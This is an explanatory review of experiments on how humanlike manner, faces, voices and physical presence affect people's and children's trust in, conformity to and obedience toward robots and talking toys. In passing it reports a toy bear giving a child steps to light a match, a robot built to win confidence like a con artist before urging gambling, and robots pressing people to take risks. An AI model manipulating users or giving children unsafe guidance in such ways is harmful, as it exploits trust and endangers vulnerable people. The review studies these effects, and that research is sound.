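In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested the effect of a humanlike manner in driving, where trust has consequences. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, others used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest used the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice.

People trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a voice than when the same car had neither. The difference appeared in behavioural and physiological measures as well as questionnaires, so people weren't merely being polite. When the researchers simulated a crash that another driver had clearly caused, people blamed the self-driving car less if it was Iris.

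This study is one of the cleaner demonstrations that manner can raise trust without any change in competence, because both cars drove identically. It can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the name or the gender, since all three were added together. It also measured trust in what a machine does, whereas a chatbot can cause harm mainly through what it says. The result about blame may be just as relevant to harm, because an owner who makes excuses for a likeable device after a bad answer will probably keep using it for longer.

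*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with 30 people and a four-legged robot. When the robot failed at a task, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust when the robot was delivering building materials and 38% when it was gathering information, though an apology doesn't make a robot more reliable. Everyone seems to have received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. The regained trust related mostly to how the robot communicated, and people only partly regained confidence in its competence.

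### Faces, gestures and warm words

Experiments like these tend to involve one machine and a few dozen people. Xu and colleagues combined results from experiments in which researchers made a machine more or less humanlike in some respect. They included 44 results on trust, covering 4,147 participants, and 25 on social presence, covering 2,498.

| What the researchers varied | Results on trust | Average *r* | Results on social presence | Average *r* |
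|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 4 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 4 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Face and gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 1 | 0.69 |
| All cues, including touch | 44 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 25 | 0.17 to 0.18 |

The ranges arise because some papers reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure includes those results as zeros, and the higher one excludes them.

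Overall, humanlike cues raised trust slightly. The correlation was 0.14, which means that about 57 of 100 people would trust the more humanlike machine and 43 of 100 the less humanlike one. Looking human affected trust less than moving or talking like a human, which is some evidence against the idea that a toy's shape is the main problem. The correlation of 0.69 for faces deserves little weight because it comes from a single experiment, in which 24 people worked with a robot arm that either did or didn't appear to look at them.

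The figure for language also needs careful reading, because not every comparison in that row concerns manner. In one experiment with 81 people, a Pepper robot either spoke warmly or didn't, and either made mistakes or didn't. Avoiding mistakes affected trust about twice as much as warmth did (roughly 0.33 against 0.15), though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Warm language also made up for the robot's mistakes in how likeable people found it. Overtrust might begin this way, if someone keeps listening to a pleasant machine that is often wrong.

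Xu and colleagues left out papers that measured trust only through behaviour, so the table reflects what people say in questionnaires. Some experiments do suggest an effect on behaviour. In one that Xu and colleagues describe, a robot that appeared to look at people made them feel more moral pressure and was better at getting them to donate.

Humanlike cues also raised trust more in experiments where the robot was physically present. If that holds generally, the body and the manner reinforce each other, and "little buddy" would have more influence coming from a bear on the pillow than from an app. But the comparison is between separate experiments that differed in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis, though one worth testing. The same analysis found that university students responded less to humanlike cues than other participants did, so experiments on students may underestimate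 the effect on everyone else.

A toy designer chooses a face as well as a voice. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*, Barrow and Moore (2025) tested whether baby-like features make a robot seem trustworthy. They showed 32 people eight faces on Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. The faces differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Participants rated each face and decided how much money to entrust to it in a game.

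Round eyes raised trust on both measures. On a seven-point scale, the four faces with round eyes averaged 4.3 and the four with narrow eyes 3.7. Larger eyes did not raise trust overall, and some participants described them as "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The robot did not speak, and people saw all eight faces one after another, which must have drawn attention to the differences. The experiment shows that a face can change a first impression, but not whether that impression would last after the robot gave a bad answer.

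### When a humanlike manner backfires

Suspicion is the best-documented reason humanlike cues can lower trust. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on robots working as salesclerks. When a robot was trying to persuade people, making it more humanlike made it seem less sincere to them, which affected their attitudes and behaviour as customers.

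One explanation comes from the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Vonschallen and colleagues also describe. People learn over time how others try to influence them, and they become wary when they recognise the tactics. They may become wary of a machine that seems to have a mind because it can also seem to have a motive. This wariness depends on noticing the attempt to persuade, so a toy bear that praised its maker's other toys might make an adult suspicious, but the same bear explaining how matches work probably would not.

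Near-human looks can also unsettle people. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but recoil from robots that look almost human, an idea known as the "uncanny valley". Researchers are still testing whether this happens as Mori described. The effect should matter far more for realistic androids than for teddy bears, which don't look close to human.

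People do not always trust a more humanlike system more. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, people disclosed less to an on-screen character when its voice and face were mismatched (a human voice with a machinelike face, or a synthetic voice with a human face) than when they matched. In another, people felt a stronger sense of social presence with a plain text box than with a stick figure. Some people also regard machines as more objective than humans, so a chatty manner could make a factual answer less credible to them.

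These results suggest that humanlike cues make people more likely to believe an answer mainly when the cues fit together, the listener likes the speaker and has no reason to suspect its motives, and the answer is hard to check. A talking bear in a bedroom meets most of these conditions, and a friendly voice in a phone app can too. A sales robot in a shop meets few of them.

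## Do children believe robots and talking toys?

Young children usually believe a robot at first, and many stop once they find out that it has been wrong, much as they do with people. Robots and talking dolls have also led some children to give answers they knew, or should have known, were wrong, though the effects were small. Researchers have barely tested whether children believe words from a toy bear more than the same words from a tablet, which is the most important question about such a toy.

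### The selective-trust experiment

A four-year-old can't give a dependable answer to a question like "How much do you trust this robot?", so psychologists look at whom she chooses to believe. Selective trust means choosing by cues such as past accuracy, and the usual experiment has four steps:

1. The child watches two informants name familiar objects. One gets the names right and the other gets them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe.
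2. The researcher brings out an object the child has never seen and asks which informant she would like to ask about it.
3. Each informant gives the object a different made-up name.
4. The researcher asks the child what she thinks the object is called.

The names are made up so that the child can't already know the answer and has to rely on an informant. A child who picked at random would side with the accurate informant half the time. If a group does so much more often, the children must be using the informants' past accuracy.

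*Honest machines*, a review of research on how children and adults trust technology, describes Tong and colleagues' meta-analysis of such experiments. Children aged 4 to 6 consistently gave more weight to an informant's accuracy than to its social characteristics, but younger children did not. This is one reason to expect a cuddly toy to have more influence on a three-year-old than on a five-year-old.

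The experiment measures the belief part of the harm formula. A child risks nothing by accepting a new word for an odd-looking object, so the result doesn't show whether she would do something risky because of what the informant said.

### A robot that pays attention

In *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), Breazeal, Harris and colleagues tested 17 children aged 3 to 5 with two furry robots called DragonBots. One was yellow and the other green, and both had animated faces shown on built-in phones, so they looked more like talking toys than most research robots do.

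The researchers varied how responsive the robots were instead of how accurate. One robot looked at whoever was speaking. The other moved about as often, but at random times, and looked in random directions except when it was talking. Both robots told the children about a favourite animal, and most children later remembered at least one fact from each robot.

When the experimenter showed the children an animal that nobody could name, 14 of the 17 chose to ask the responsive robot. The robots then gave the animal different names. Eleven children accepted the responsive robot's name and three accepted the other robot's, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

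The children liked the responsive robot about as much as the other one. They gave the two robots almost the same number of stickers and were equally keen to play with both again. A robot's attentiveness may therefore affect whether children believe it but not whether they want it as a friend.

This could matter for AI toys because a language model can reply to whatever a child says, while Hello Barbie could do so only roughly with its scripted lines. However, the experiment varied where the robots looked and when they moved, and their speech was scripted. An app on a tablet can also respond to a child, but it can't turn its head towards her.

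### After a wrong answer

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly people lose trust. In an online word-guessing game, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults each played with one partner, either a young woman or a Nao robot, shown only in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an object, the player chose a name, and the game showed which was correct. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

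In the first round, before the children knew how accurate their partner was, 61% of those with the woman and 62% of those with the robot accepted their partner's suggestion. Guessing would have produced 33%, so perhaps four in ten children were relying on the partner and the rest were guessing. If so, a more convincing device could still increase belief substantially.

Trust rose as the partner kept being right. After its first mistake, 57% to 68% of children still accepted the next suggestion, depending on the version of the game. After the second mistake, 25% to 43% did in most versions, about what guessing would give. Adults kept trusting the partner for longer. Between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game, acceptance fell by 33 percentage points among adults and 45 points among children aged 6 and 7. Children aged 4 and 5 did not differ significantly from either group.

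The researchers had not planned the comparison with adults in advance, and it combined results for the human and robot partners. So it shows that school-age children are less forgiving of mistakes than adults are, but not that they are especially suspicious of robots.

The partner's reaction to its own mistakes also affected children's trust. Some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some also apologised, and some gloated that they had given the wrong answer on purpose. Children aged 6 and 7 kept more trust in a robot that apologised than in a woman who did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may have heard the woman's apology as politeness and the robot's as sincere. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect would be worth testing with a toy because chatbots apologise readily.

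Children in this game learned of every mistake immediately, from a buzzer and a red cross on the screen. A toy bear in a bedroom gives no such signal, so a child may never learn that it was wrong about the moon. Checking past accuracy also doesn't protect anyone from an answer that is correct but dangerous. Kumma's steps for lighting a match were accurate, and a week of correct answers about dinosaurs is the kind of record that leads a five-year-old to believe a bear about matches.

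Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, found that younger children trusted an inaccurate adult more than an inaccurate robot, but older children did not. They tested 120 children in Singapore, aged 3 to 5. Each child watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. The same informant then named new objects, and the child could accept or reject the names.

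*Do children really have a trust bias*, an earlier conference abstract by Li and Yow, gives some background. Young children often believe what people tell them, whatever the person's record, and Li and Yow wanted to know whether they believe robots in the same way. They seem not to, or not as much, which counts against the common fear that the youngest children are the most gullible about machines. Using a single informant also makes the experiment more like life with a toy, because a child alone with a talking bear has no other informant to choose.

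### Robots against people

In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children choosing between a robot and a human sided with whichever had been accurate. If both had been accurate, they chose the robot more often. Younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older ones leaned increasingly towards the human, especially when the human had been reliable.

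The New Daily (2023) reports an experiment with three- and five-year-olds in which a woman misnamed familiar objects and a Nao robot named them correctly. The five-year-olds tended to accept the robot's names for new objects. The researchers then replaced Nao, which has a head, arms and legs, with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck, and the five-year-olds again tended to accept the robot's names. They evidently did not need a robot to have a humanlike body to believe it over a person.

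In the first experiment, older children leaned towards the human, while in the second they leaned towards the robot more than younger children did. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the woman in the second experiment had been wrong, and the five-year-olds could have been following the more accurate informant. When both informants are reliable, children can't use accuracy to choose between them, and older children may reason that people know best what things are called.

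The subject of the question also matters. According to *Honest machines*, Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch let children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 choose whether to ask a voice assistant or a person. Older children were more likely to ask the voice assistant for facts, but preferred to ask a person for personal information. Wang, Tong and Danovitch found that adults preferred the internet to a human teacher as a source of information, while children preferred the teacher. Noles and colleagues found that five-year-olds and adults chose a search engine over a person, but younger children mostly chose the person.

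These studies suggest that children gradually learn what machines are good for. A seven-year-old might sensibly ask a speaker how far away the sun is, and ask her mother why a friend is upset. But how to light a match is also a factual question, and older children, who trust machines more for facts, could be more likely to believe the answer, whether it comes from a toy or a phone.

### Three robots and an eye test

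People sometimes repeat an answer they don't believe. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The correct answer was obvious, but everyone in the room except the participant was working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer to two-thirds of the questions. On those questions, participants gave the group's answer 32% of the time. Changing one's answer to match what others say is called conformity.

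In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Nao robots, each 58 cm tall and introduced by name. The robots answered aloud before the participant did and were wrong on 12 of 18 questions. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people who gave wrong answers, or with the robots. The people's wrong answers made the adults less accurate, but the robots' wrong answers did not.

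The researchers then took the robots to a primary school near Plymouth in England and told 43 children aged 7 to 9 that they were doing an "eye test". The children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth. If these figures refer to the 12 misleading questions, as they seem to, the robots caused about one and a half extra mistakes per child. Of the children's wrong answers, 74% matched the robots'. Random mistakes would match only about half the time, because each question had two wrong options. Accuracy did not fall on the questions the robots answered correctly, so the children weren't simply distracted.

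This result is good evidence that robots can change what children say, but weaker evidence that they change what children believe, since the right answer was in plain view. Some children may have doubted what they saw, while others may have found it awkward to disagree aloud with three robots that occasionally turned to look at them. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the robots may also have gained authority from the experimenter, who treated them as participants. A parent who gives a child a talking toy could give it authority in a similar way.

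The experiment had no group of children with human peers, because it is difficult to get several children to act convincingly, so it can't establish whether robots put more pressure on a child than classmates would. It also didn't show the robots to any child on a screen.

The adults' resistance fits poorly with Reeves and Nass's theory, which predicts that everyone responds to machines socially. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, thought the robots were "too small, too toylike" to influence adults, and that more authoritative robots might influence them. Adults said afterwards that they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough. The robots' toylike appearance may have made them easy for adults to dismiss, but they still influenced the children.

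### The doll and the box

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) used a talking toy doll called My Friend Cayla, which looks and sounds like a toddler. A researcher controlled its speech from a phone. Forty children aged 4 to 10 answered questions, shown in short videos, about whether certain actions were OK. Two questions were moral (teasing and hitting another child), and three concerned social conventions, such as wearing a costume to daycare. Some children then played noughts and crosses with either the doll or an adult and answered the same questions again, but this time their partner answered first and always said the action was OK. A control group answered both times without a partner.

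Children changed answers from "not OK" to "OK" more often with either the adult or the doll than in the control group, but the adult had more influence. The median child changed 40% of the answers with the adult and 20% with the doll. The adult's effect was significant for conventions but not for moral questions, and the reverse was true for the doll.

There is only weak evidence that a doll can persuade children that hitting is fine. Only 12 children had the doll. The p-values were 0.048 for all questions and 0.033 for the moral ones, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The researchers also suspect that some children were testing the doll to see how it would react. One child stared at Cayla, disagreed with it on the first question and then answered "OK" to the next three.

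The second part of the experiment measured behaviour. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat, asked the child not to look inside, and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute the partner encouraged the child to look, starting with "Did you hear that?" and ending with a direct instruction to open the box.

| Partner | Children | Average wait before opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 min 53 s |
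| Adult | 12 | 3 min 51 s |
| Cayla doll | 8 | 4 min 58 s |

Eight children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. The doll had almost no success. One boy told it, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," and moved the box further away. Several children treated the doll as a younger child who still had to learn the rules. With only eight children in the group, the experiment can't rule out that a doll would persuade, say, one child in four, but it doesn't support the idea that children obey toys.

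*Honest machines* cites a study by Fong and colleagues that fits this result. In that study, children prioritized a person's instructions on how things should be done over a robot's. A child whose parents have forbidden matches might keep to the rule whatever a toy bear says. Cayla was an unlikely authority, though, because it had a toddler's voice and a short list of recorded phrases. Williams and colleagues expected a doll that looked or sounded like an adult to be more effective. Kumma says "little buddy", as an older friend might, but nobody has tested whether that gives a bear more authority than Cayla had.

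The doll experiment also shows a weakness in questionnaires, because children's ratings of how clever, lifelike or truthful the doll was did not predict whether they changed their answers. One boy, Avery, never went along with Cayla and often scolded it, but afterwards said it always told the truth.

### A friend or a source of facts

A child can want a robot as a friend (social trust) without relying on it for facts (competency or epistemic trust), and making a robot more humanlike may affect the two differently. A 2021 meta-analysis of 20 studies of children, by Rebecca Stower and colleagues, found tentative evidence that humanlike features reduce trust in a robot's competence. Those features seemed to raise or lower social trust depending on whether researchers asked children questions or watched what they did. Many of the studies were too small to be dependable. Among adults, by contrast,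 humanlike cues raised trust slightly in the experiments pooled by Xu and colleagues.

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 287 children aged 6 to 9, who saw pictures of Nao robots that were identical except for colour. The researchers described one robot as able to think and remember, one as having feelings such as love and sadness, one as able to feel hunger and pain, and one as having none of these abilities. In the first study, 95 children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

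| How the researchers described the robot | Want to be friends | How nice it is | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks and remembers | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| Has emotions | 2.38 | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Has bodily feelings | 2.17 | 2.21 | 1.86 |
| None of these | 1.19 | 1.48 | 1.27 |

Any kind of mind made the robot more appealing as a friend and as a teacher. The robot with emotions scored highest for niceness and the thinking robot scored highest for learning, although the difference in their learning scores was not significant. In a later study, when the children had to choose between robots, they trusted the thinking robot over the emotional one on factual questions, but not in a social situation.

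This separation appears to develop at about age 7 or 8 and strengthen as children get older. On this evidence, advertising a toy bear as loving would make it more appealing to a nine-year-old as a friend, but would not increase the child's trust in its factual claims as much. A six-year-old might not separate the two. However, the children rated pictures with a line or two of description, and a bear they can hug may affect them differently.

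Flanagan and colleagues found something similar in their word game. Children who thought the robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more, but believing that it could think for itself or tell good from bad made no clear difference. Adults who saw the robot as more humanlike trusted it less.

Even if children doubt a toy's facts, trusting it socially can harm them. For example, a child who doubts what a toy bear says might still tell it where the spare key is. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Cindy Bethel and others in which children were as willing to tell a secret to a robot as to an adult, after similar amounts of prompting.

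### What children think the devices are

Children view different machines differently. *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children's conceptualization of social robots* cites a study in which children aged 4 to 11 judged a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Amazon's Alexa and a Nao robot. The children had different beliefs about each device's agency, roughly its ability to plan and act on its own. Another study found that both children and adults attributed more physical and emotional experiences to humanoid robots than to robots with mechanical faces.

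Druga and Williams, in *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys*, observed 27 children aged 4 to 10 as they played with Alexa, Google Home, the Cayla doll, the Cozmo robot, a toy dinosaur and a chatbot. Most of those aged 6 to 10 thought the devices were smarter than themselves, saying the devices had access to more information. Children aged 4 to 6 were less sure. Younger children tested what the devices were by asking them to eat an apple or open a door. Many children missed Cozmo's most advanced features and had trouble reading its expressions, but they had firm opinions about voices and thought Alexa's was nicer than Google Home's.

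So older children may respect a device more as a source of information while regarding it less as a living thing. Experiments with furry robots also suggest this. In one, described in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, children aged 3 to 5 played with a robotic cat or seal and answered questions such as whether it needed food. The older children attributed fewer biological properties to it. They were also more likely to say it was alive if it reacted to what they did, whereas younger children were more likely to call an unresponsive robot alive.

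Telling children that a robot is only a machine can reduce their trust in it somewhat. *Honest machines* summarises work by Van Straten and colleagues in which children aged 8 to 10 trusted a robot less and felt less close to it when it was open about being a machine without human psychological abilities. The same team's results from 144 children aged 8 to 9 were less clear. The team concluded that children may not see a humanoid robot as closer to a technology than to a person, even after hearing repeatedly that it is a machine.

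One objection is that adults are imposing their own categories on children. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, suggests that children who grow up with talking machines may have a different idea of what is unique to humans. A seven-year-old who says that Alexa thinks may not mean that it thinks the way she does. This is a good reason to interpret interviews carefully, but it matters less for harm, because what a child does after hearing an answer has the same consequences whatever she means by "thinks".

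### Older students and language models

Most of these studies used robots or toys with scripted or prerecorded speech, and some are nearly a decade old. Recent work has begun to cover students who already use language models, but it is more about teenagers and chatbots than small children and toys.

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students (average age 17.7) discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot. The robot was a Furhat, the same type Barrow and Moore used, and it ran on its own but with prepared arguments. It argued for the right answer on six statements and the wrong one on two. Students chose an answer, heard the robot's argument and then gave a final answer.

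The students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases (84%). They gave up a correct answer in 34 of the 45 disagreements where the robot was wrong (76%), and switched in 83 of the 94 where it was right (88%). Better students were no more resistant than weaker ones. Students who used language models more than average were more likely to follow the robot on the questions it got wrong, but this could easily be chance because the researchers compared many personal characteristics.

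Students switched in 94% of disagreements when the robot seemed certain and 71% when it seemed uncertain. But the researchers conveyed certainty through wording as well as through the voice and face. The robot said things like "I'm convinced" or "I'm a little unsure", and a student reading those phrases on a screen might have reacted the same way. Four plausible arguments about resistance and current may also be enough to make a 17-year-old doubt an answer without a robot. The study had no group that read the arguments, so it doesn't show that the robot's face or presence persuaded anyone.

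*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that young people can trust an AI system too much even when it has no physical form. Students aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots, and the researchers compared the students' trust in them with the chatbots' scores on a set of design criteria. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality justified. High-school students' trust matched quality more closely, and they wanted a chatbot to admit its limits. The two age groups worked in different settings and had different lessons, so age may not explain the difference. The younger students may also have trusted their chatbots more because they had built them.

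### What follows at each age

For children under 3, a physical device could affect whether they understand an answer at all. Flanagan and colleagues describe the "video deficit", which many studies have found: children this young fail to learn new words or the location of a hidden object from a video but learn them easily from a live demonstration. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of work with infants and toddlers, found that they can learn from robots in several situations, though studies are few. In one experiment mentioned in *Honest machines*, two-year-olds completed an action that a robot had started, but only if the robot had made eye contact with them. A toy in the room might therefore teach a toddler something that a cartoon would not. But an interactive app also differs from a video, so the toy's advantage over a tablet could be smaller.

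An attentive manner can influence which robot a 3- to 5-year-old believes, and children this age can stop trusting a machine that makes obvious mistakes. The greater danger is probably an answer that is correct but unsafe, or wrong in a way the child can't detect. Parents can't count on a child this young to notice that a toy shouldn't be explaining matches.

From about 6 to 9, children are quicker than adults to drop a partner that keeps being wrong, but they may still go along with robots even when they can see that the robots are wrong. The children in Flanagan's study had one partner on a video and immediate proof of each mistake, while those in Vollmer's sat with three robots that all agreed, and got no feedback. A talking toy is a single partner, as in Flanagan's study, but children get no feedback on its mistakes, as in Vollmer's, so neither result applies directly. For teenagers,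 good arguments and a confident tone may matter more than what the device looks like, so a phone could plausibly cause the same harm.

All of these ages raise the same difficulty for anyone who wants to isolate the effect of a toy's body:

| Experiment | Ages | What participants saw or met | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breazeal and colleagues | 3–5 | Two furry robots in the room | More and less responsive robots |
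| Li and Yow | 3–5 | A robot or an adult | Robot and human, accurate and inaccurate |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4–7, adults | A robot or a woman on video | Robot and human, reactions to mistakes |
| Williams and colleagues | 4–10 | A talking doll or an adult in the room | Doll, adult and no partner |
| Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi | 6–9 | Pictures of robots | Descriptions of the robots' minds |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 7–9, adults | Three robots in the room, or three people (adults only) | Robots, people and no partners |
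| González-Oliveras and colleagues | About 17 | A robot head in the room | Right and wrong answers, levels of certainty |

These experiments compared robots with people or with other robots. None gave one group a physical device and another group the same words on a screen, so they can show that children believe machines but not that a physical body is the reason.

The screen would not necessarily have less influence. *Honest machines* describes recent experiments by Nielsen, Sommer and their colleagues in which children sometimes treated a way of doing things as more binding when they saw it on a screen than when a person showed them live. The researchers call this the "digital screen effect" and suggest that it comes from children's long experience with characters on devices. If the effect extends to talking characters in apps, a cartoon bear on a tablet might influence some children as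 much as a physical toy does.

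## Will people follow a robot into danger or wrongdoing?

In experiments, adults have followed a robot away from a marked exit during a staged fire, and have obeyed a robot that told them to press buttons they thought gave another person electric shocks. The robot's body seems to explain little of this. People respond more to the job they think a robot has, and many probably also assume that a university wouldn't let anything terrible happen.

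### Obeying without believing

A person can obey a robot without believing anything it has said, for example by continuing to copy numbers because the robot insists on it. The harm formula leaves out such cases.

People also obey for different reasons. A security guard has authority by role, from being put in charge of a door, while a mountain guide has authority by expertise, because walkers think the guide knows the way. The difference matters most after a mistake, because getting lost gives people a reason to stop following the guide, while a guard who makes a mistake is still in charge of the door.

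### The robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether a robot gains authority by appearing to be an expert. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled it, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

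While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs over it.

Everyone followed the robot, including those who had seen it go wrong. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) gives the number as 26 out of 26, so the true rate in this situation is probably above about 87%. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

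The project had 42 volunteers in total, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). For several of them the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the alarm itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. (Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* says that most people did so, but the institute's own account says only "some".)

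Participants had some reason to follow the robot to the back exit. A building may well have a better way out that visitors don't know about, and an emergency robot might have the floor plan. Several participants said afterwards that the robot's illuminated sign had made it seem legitimate. The researchers didn't test a plain illuminated arrow pointing the same way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the robot's body from that of its sign.

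In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the robot in the smoke became an "authority figure" to people under time pressure. But the simulations had neither smoke nor a physical robot, so either could explain the difference.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

A dull task is a better test of authority by role, because telling someone to carry on takes no expertise. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked people to spend up to 80 minutes changing file extensions from .jpg to .png. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter gave increasingly firm prods, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue." Anyone who still insisted on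 leaving could go.

For half of the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and for the others it was a small Nao robot with a childlike voice. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of people obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot. Many argued with the robot or proposed compromises, and some thought it might be broken but carried on.

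So the robot had much less authority than a person, but a fair amount for such a small machine. But participants had other reasons to continue. The researchers told them they were helping the engineering department test a robot with advanced artificial intelligence, and stopping early may have felt like spoiling the test. The researchers' paper, quoted in UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014), also suggests that people may attribute the robot's authority to a person. Participants who seemed to obey Nao may have been obeying the staff who put it on the desk.

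Researchers at SWPS University in Poland published a similar experiment in 2025 with Pepper, a humanoid robot about twice as tall as Nao. In it, 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a person. The gap was smaller than in Canada, but the two experiments differed in country, year and robot, so it's unclear which of these differences narrowed it. Participants also worked more slowly for the robot, renaming an average of 224 files compared with 355 for the person.

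Boredom is a mild price for obedience, and people who put up with it for a robot might still refuse to hurt someone.

### Electric shocks

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but about two-thirds of the participants in his best-known version went to the end of the scale. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports a shorter version in which either a professor or a robot gave the orders. The scale stopped at the tenth button, supposedly 150 volts, because researchers now consider the full procedure too distressing.

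In each group, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten buttons. In the professor's group, one person refused at the seventh button and another at the ninth, while in the robot's group two people refused at the eighth. Maj told Science in Poland that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first study to show that people will harm another human when a robot tells them to.

The matching percentages don't establish that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the real gap could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. No participant got the orders from a loudspeaker or a screen, so a printed instruction to press the next button might have worked almost as well.

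Milgram's own research gives some reason to think presence matters. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone from outside the room, only about one person in five obeyed to the end. Milgram thought that people dreaded seeming rude to the experimenter in person. If a robot in the room causes even part of that awkwardness, its instructions will be harder to refuse than the same instructions from an app.

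### Encouragement instead of orders

Chatbots and toys are more likely to encourage people than to give them orders. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, tested encouragement with 180 students, mostly women, who played a gambling game on a computer. Each key press pumped up a balloon and added a penny to the player's winnings. Players could bank the money at any time, but they lost that balloon's winnings if it burst first. Everyone played with 30 balloons.

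One group played alone. A second group played with a Pepper robot in the room, which explained the game and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper explained the game and then urged players on with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

The median player with the encouraging robot pumped 23% more than the median player who was alone, and burst 38% more balloons. Players with the silent robot behaved much like those who were alone, so the robot's physical presence made little difference to how much risk people took unless it spoke.

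It's less clear that the encouragement harmed anyone. The balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so a player who always stops after *n* pumps can expect to win, for each balloon:

Average winnings = n × (128 − n) / 128 pence

The expected winnings per balloon are 23 pence for 30 pumps and 30.5 pence for 50, with a peak of 32 pence at 64. The robot spoke when a player stopped before 50 pumps or when a balloon burst, so much of its advice was sound. Players encouraged by the robot won about 20% more money than those who played alone.

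More worryingly, people who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, but those with the encouraging robot did not. In a game with worse odds, ignoring bursts would cost them money.

Since Pepper also explained the game, players may have taken its remarks as a hint about what the researchers wanted. No players read the same remarks on the screen or heard them from a plain speaker. Hanoch and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether a digital assistant or an on-screen character would have had the same influence.

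Alexander Aroyo and colleagues tried a friendlier approach in an experiment published in 2018. People went on a treasure hunt with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, which asked them personal questions, offered hints and later suggested that they gamble their winnings. The researchers modelled this on how con artists win someone's confidence before asking for anything valuable. Participants tended to reveal sensitive information, take the robot's suggestions and gamble. This experiment didn't compare the robot with a screen either, but it shows that a robot can get people to take risks without having authority over them.

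### When being in charge makes a robot less persuasive

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto measured how much Pepper's suggestions changed people's answers when the robot played two different roles. Their 32 volunteers did tasks such as memorising a sequence of items, gave an answer, heard the robot's suggestion and answered again. According to the university's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, in one version Pepper was the experimenter and the only "person" the volunteer dealt with. In the other, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

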